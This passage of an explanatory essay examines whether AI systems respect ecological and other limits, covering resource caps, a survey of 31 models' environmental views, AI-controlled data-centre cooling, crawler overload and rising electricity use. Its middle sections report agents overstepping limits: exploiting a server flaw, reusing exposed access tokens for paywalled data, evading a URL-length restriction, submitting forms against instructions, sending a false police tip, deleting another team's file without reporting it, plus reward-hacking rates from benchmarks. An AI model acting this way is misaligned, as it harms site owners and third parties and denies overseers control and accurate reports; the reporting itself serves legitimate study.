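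Caps also depend on somebody setting them at the right level. O'Neill and colleagues write that caps guarantee sustainability, but Canada capped its cod catch every year and set the cap too high. An international cap faces the coordination problem that slows climate agreements, since a country that limits its own data centres may see them built elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues say that people already know how to deal with climate change and that the obstacle is acting on that knowledge, but the caps they propose face the same obstacle.

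Critics of planned economies have long argued that no central authority could do all the calculations needed to allocate resources well. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might be able to do them. But a planner also needs honest information from people who gain by exaggerating their needs. An AI planner would also have to respect ecological limits itself, and the caps were supposed to make that unnecessary.

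### The Earth alignment principle

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) makes a less radical proposal to governments, companies and investors. The principle is that people should develop and use AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) summarises its three criteria. AI should speed up the shift to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. It should be available fairly, without concentrating power. It should also support social trust and reliable information.

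The argument for such a broad principle is that AI's largest effects may come from how people use it. A solar-powered data centre could still help a company find more oil. Governments that followed the principle would classify an AI system as "high" or "unacceptable" risk if it clearly threatened the stability of the Earth. Companies would have to report their products' wider effects as well as their own emissions.

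The principle is hard to apply because it has no agreed measure. Gaffney and colleagues describe a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment, but do not explain how to place a system on it. The criteria can also conflict, for example when cheaper access to AI helps poorer countries but also increases electricity use. O'Neill and colleagues suggest using the Doughnut's indicators as the measure. This would make progress easier to track but would not settle such conflicts.

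Enforcement is the larger gap. Gaffney and colleagues say compliance mechanisms are urgently needed, but they don't design one. They also note that in January 2025 the new US administration revoked an executive order on AI that had included environmental considerations. The Earth alignment principle currently has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, so a government or company that ignores it faces no penalty.

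## What deployed systems say and do about resources

Few developers train their models to stay within limits on ecological damage, but anyone can ask a finished model about the environment. Models usually give more pro-environmental answers than the public does, but the answers change with the wording of the question and with who seems to be asking. They are also weak evidence of what a system will do when it runs a cooling plant or when a website blocks its access.

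### An environmental survey of 31 models

The German government has surveyed public attitudes to the environment every two years since 1996, and in 2024 it questioned 2,552 people. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) put 17 of the same questions to 31 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Seven questions concern feelings, such as outrage at deforestation. The other ten concern opinions, including whether growth has natural limits that the industrialised world reached long ago, and whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. The answers produce two scores, each from 0 to 10.

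Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. But 22 fell within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68 per cent of Germans. Most models therefore resemble a fairly green member of the public more than an activist. Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic link between a model's answers and its size, release year or country of origin.

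The models also gave advice on heating, electricity, travel and food. Following it could cut a person's carbon dioxide emissions by less than one tonne to about five tonnes a year, depending on the model and on how the person lived before. Models that expressed greener opinions mostly gave advice that would cut emissions more, although DeepSeek-Chat expressed green opinions but gave advice that would cut emissions only modestly.

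The models gave less impressive answers to questions about money. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models answered between €50 and €200, while the German Environment Agency puts the damage at €300. Most models also put the economic cost of a tonne at least as high as the price they recommended. If a tonne does €150 of damage and costs €100 to emit, a firm that earns €120 by emitting it will go ahead, and society as a whole loses €30. Eleven models gave prices of up to €100, close to the average European permit price of about €73 in 2025, so they may have been repeating the market price.

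Answers about the largest sums depended heavily on wording. The amount a model would invest to preserve ecosystems could vary by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for an answer in billions or trillions. A model that answered "5" both times would have changed its valuation a thousandfold. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that models handle very large numbers badly, and they warn against reading much into these answers. They had already excluded three models whose answers depended on the order of the options, and five that failed simple questions such as whether Paris is in Spain.

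Three models were also given prompts that said who was asking, such as "I am a CFO" or a statement that the user worked for an environmental charity. Across six professional roles, this moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by an average of 1.93 points from its usual position on the two scales, Grok 4.1 by 1.63 and GPT-5.2 by 0.74. These shifts are large, since the usual scores of all 31 models lie between about 6 and 10. Charity workers got greener answers, while economic liberals got less green ones. A mining executive and a conservationist who ask the same model about the same marsh could therefore get different impressions of its values.

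### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec has been based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the five is specifically about the environment. Harm minimisation could cover a chemical spill, but faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, so a model asked for a lawful plan to enlarge a quarry would presumably help.

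Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, goes further by including the welfare of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh. Claude should also respect what it inherits and can't replace, including in the natural world. This is close to concern for nature for its own sake, but it doesn't set a limit on, for example, how much groundwater can be used. Claude has to balance it against the user's wishes, economic benefits and much else.

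These documents also make it harder to test what models learn by themselves. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so when Claude argues for protecting a wetland, the company may have deliberately trained it to show that concern. That would be good news for people who want to design restraint into AI, but it would not support the view that restraint comes with intelligence.

### From stated values to conduct

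No model had to give up reward to agree in a survey that people should live more modestly, and the question itself brought up the environment. An AI that schedules pumps for a farm gets no such cue. In the steel-beam tests, Opus 5 reliably rejected impossible designs only when feasibility was the sole question, which shows how much a cue can matter. Kunkel and colleagues say that models may look green "on paper" without being able to carry out the changes they favour. They also cite a 2025 study by van der Ven and colleagues, in which chatbots preferred small technical fixes and avoided blaming powerful companies.

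Tests of behaviour are better evidence than questionnaires, but they can also mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to rank models even though they gave inaccurate rates of bad behaviour. Nobody has published a comparable check on environmental questionnaires, such as comparing a model's survey score with the amount of water it uses as a manager.

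### An AI in charge of a cooling plant

Some AI systems control physical resources, and the best-known case is the cooling of Google's data centres. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that neural networks trained on past sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent at one data centre. At that stage the system recommended settings and human operators decided whether to use them.

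In 2018 Google let a later version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use. It then chose the combination it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checked the instructions again before carrying them out. Operators set the limits and could take back control at any time. They deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the one that would have saved the most energy. Savings rose from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months.

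This is a good example of feasible planning. The AI also discovered things, such as how to use winter weather to produce colder water with less energy. But it did not have to discover that servers fail when they overheat, because the operators supplied that limit and a second system enforced it. The AI used less energy because that was its goal, not to protect its own future, and it would have done the same whether the electricity came from wind or coal.

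The saving for the whole building was smaller than 40 per cent. DeepMind said in 2016 that the improvement cut overhead, which is all the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, by 15 per cent. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, roughly Google's average at the time, a 15 per cent cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent.

Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, so a cooling system rewarded only for saving electricity can increase its reward by evaporating more water, even during a drought. Operators who want to save water have to include it in the system's goal. In 2024 Meta reported on a controller it had trained in a simulator to save both electricity and water. In a pilot, the controller cut the supply fans' electricity use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent.

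Similar methods have spread to other buildings. In 2022 DeepMind and Trane Technologies, which makes building controls, reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. They described keeping the system within its constraints as one of the main challenges.

Software can also adjust electricity demand to suit the grid. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 per cent for three hours during peak demand. Users had indicated beforehand how much delay each job could tolerate, and the software slowed the flexible jobs first. The software received the grid operator's limit as a target it could measure immediately, but it would receive no comparable request from an ecosystem.

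### Crawlers that overload small websites

Companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which crawlers competing for training data brought down small code-hosting websites. The harm was unintended, but together the crawlers sent as much traffic as an attack would.

A website's capacity works like a common-pool resource. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and 20 crawlers each send ten. Each crawler uses only a tenth of the capacity, but together they send twice as many requests as the server can handle, so it slows down or fails for everyone, including the crawlers. Unlike a fish stock, the capacity returns as soon as the traffic stops. The lasting damage is to the people who run the site and pay the bills. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in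 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, at a cost of more than $5,000.

Crawlers can also create more work for servers per page than human readers do. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which nearby servers keep copies of. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers.

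Language models usually don't decide how crawlers behave. Engineers set how fast a crawler sends requests and whether it obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Overloaded servers are therefore evidence about companies. Each company gains data while somebody else pays for the server, just as greenhouse gas emitters benefit while others bear much of the harm. Overloaded servers would become evidence about models if developers let agents decide how many pages to fetch. Willis and colleagues expect AI assistants to make such decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users would oversee only the general policy.

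### How agents treat explicit restrictions

In other cases the model bypassed a restriction on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees that controlled access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

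Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which a university's public analysis tool returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, including the script's own code. It read the code, found a flaw and used it to run commands on the server, which let it finish the calculations. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Claude also reached aggregate voter counts in this way, without anyone's authorisation.

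A model can comply with a limit and still defeat its purpose. Anthropic restricts the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, to block certain attacks. Several models, including Opus 5, used link shorteners to turn long addresses into short ones that the tools would accept.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, because the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping and reporting that it couldn't finish. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as with the overloaded beams. The company is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. A training program that rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize bypassing barriers will reinforce this kind of persistence.

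Some cases had different causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone. People would normally know not to invent evidence about a killing, but the instructions did not explicitly prohibit it.

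These reports describe selected cases, so they don't show how often such things happen. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tried to measure a related behaviour, reward hacking, in tests it published in December 2026. It defines reward hacking broadly, to include crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant.

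| Model | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself.

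Even the low rates could matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. Given 50 opportunities a day, an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would cheat about once every two and a half days, and one that cheats 4.1 per cent of the time would cheat about twice a day.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports higher figures from a second benchmark, CheatBench, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent, while Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75 per cent and Grok 78 per cent. The rates depend on which temptations the testers choose. Plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce the cheating, another sign that a model's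 default behaviour can differ from its behaviour after a reminder.

### From website restrictions to natural limits

A restriction on a website is more like a fishing quota than a fish stock, because someone made the rule and an agent that finds a loophole can carry on. If governments use caps to protect natural resources, how often AI systems cheat will matter a great deal. Suppose a regulator limits how much farms may pump through their metered wells, and the AI managing the aquifer finds an old well without a meter. An agent as persistent as Claude was on that university server might use the old well to deliver all the water the farms want while staying under the recorded cap.

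The rates are much weaker evidence of what a model would do where no rule exists. An agent that never broke an explicit rule could still drain a wetland that nobody had mentioned. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which comes closer to this problem, an agent had to free up limited disk space that several teams shared. It met its target by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. But a single scenario about files is a weak basis for predicting how an agent would treat a forest.

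In the engineering tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated every mechanical limit precisely, yet it has the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Skill at working out what is physically possible evidently doesn't make a model respect rules. A model can also behave well on one kind of test and less well on another. Gemini 4 models have middling rates of reward hacking, but Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded against two of them only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. A model's record on cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat living systems.

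### More efficient computing and rising electricity use

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total. In November 2026 it projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That would require growth of nearly 16 per cent a year. Even the 2030 figure would add only about 0.11 terawatts of waste heat on average, compared with the 20 terawatts that people already release. The electricity use matters because of the power stations, water and mines needed to supply it.

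By 2024, the energy Google's data centres used for cooling and other overhead had fallen to about 9 units for every 100 units used for computing. Their total electricity use still more than doubled over the four years to 2024, from 14.4 to 30.8 terawatt-hours, because Google was running far more computers.

Some of that growth may be a rebound effect, which can cancel part or all of the saving from greater efficiency. If each computation needs half as much electricity and people run 50 per cent more of them, electricity use falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they run twice as many, electricity use stays the same, and if they run more than that, it rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

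Whether the total rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing raises the amount people buy by ε per cent, and electricity accounts for a share s of the price. A 1 per cent cut in the electricity needed per computation lowers the price by s per cent and raises sales by εs per cent. Total electricity use therefore changes by about

εs − 1 per cent

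If electricity is a fifth of the price, ε has to be above 5 for total electricity use to rise, which would be an unusually strong response of demand to price. Better cooling alone is therefore unlikely to increase a data centre's total use. But a new generation of chips can lower the cost of hardware as well. If the whole price falls by the same proportion as the electricity cost, total use rises when ε is above 1.

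Electricity use doesn't always grow as fast as computing. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the amount of computing in the world's data centres had grown by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had grown by only 6 per cent. This implies that energy per unit of computing fell by about 84 per cent. Some of the demand may have existed only because computing had become cheaper, but efficiency still improved almost as fast as demand grew. Since then, AI has raised demand faster than efficiency has improved.

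*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* bases its warning of an extreme rebound on an equation for the earnings that firms keep and can reinvest:

retained earnings = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, which depends on natural resources R, labour L and capital K. The terms subtracted from it are wages (w per unit of labour), payments to investors (i per unit of capital), wear (δ per unit of capital) and net taxes (g). Better technology raises the output from given resources and can make equipment last longer. Both effects increase retained earnings, which helps firms grow. The state of the environment enters the equation only through its effect on output. A firm that destroys a marsh loses nothing by this measure unless the marsh was helping production or a government charges for the damage.

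Even a large saving may not last if output keeps growing. If an AI reduces the resources needed per unit of output by 90 per cent, and output then grows by 10 per cent a year, resource use returns to its old level after about 24 years. If output grows by 50 per cent a year, that takes less than six years. To keep resource use down, the AI would have to keep finding savings as fast as output grows.

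The argument is a thought experiment in which technology has almost no practical limits and governments barely restrain firms. Its conclusion is much weaker for an economy with enforceable caps. Firms might also run short of customers before they run short of resources, and the paper accepts that income could keep growing through online services without using more materials. But the argument still applies if every firm's AI is careful and understands ecology perfectly. Each AI could still help its owner expand, because competitors would overtake a firm that held back.

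Data centres' electricity use therefore reflects companies' decisions about what to build and sell, and their customers' decisions about what to buy, not what models have learned about limits. A model that agreed with the German survey's statement about limits to growth doesn't decide whether its developer builds another data centre. It does have some influence over how much it writes, and every extra word takes electricity to produce. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test for excessive output, but developers and users also affect the length of an answer through training, settings and prompts.
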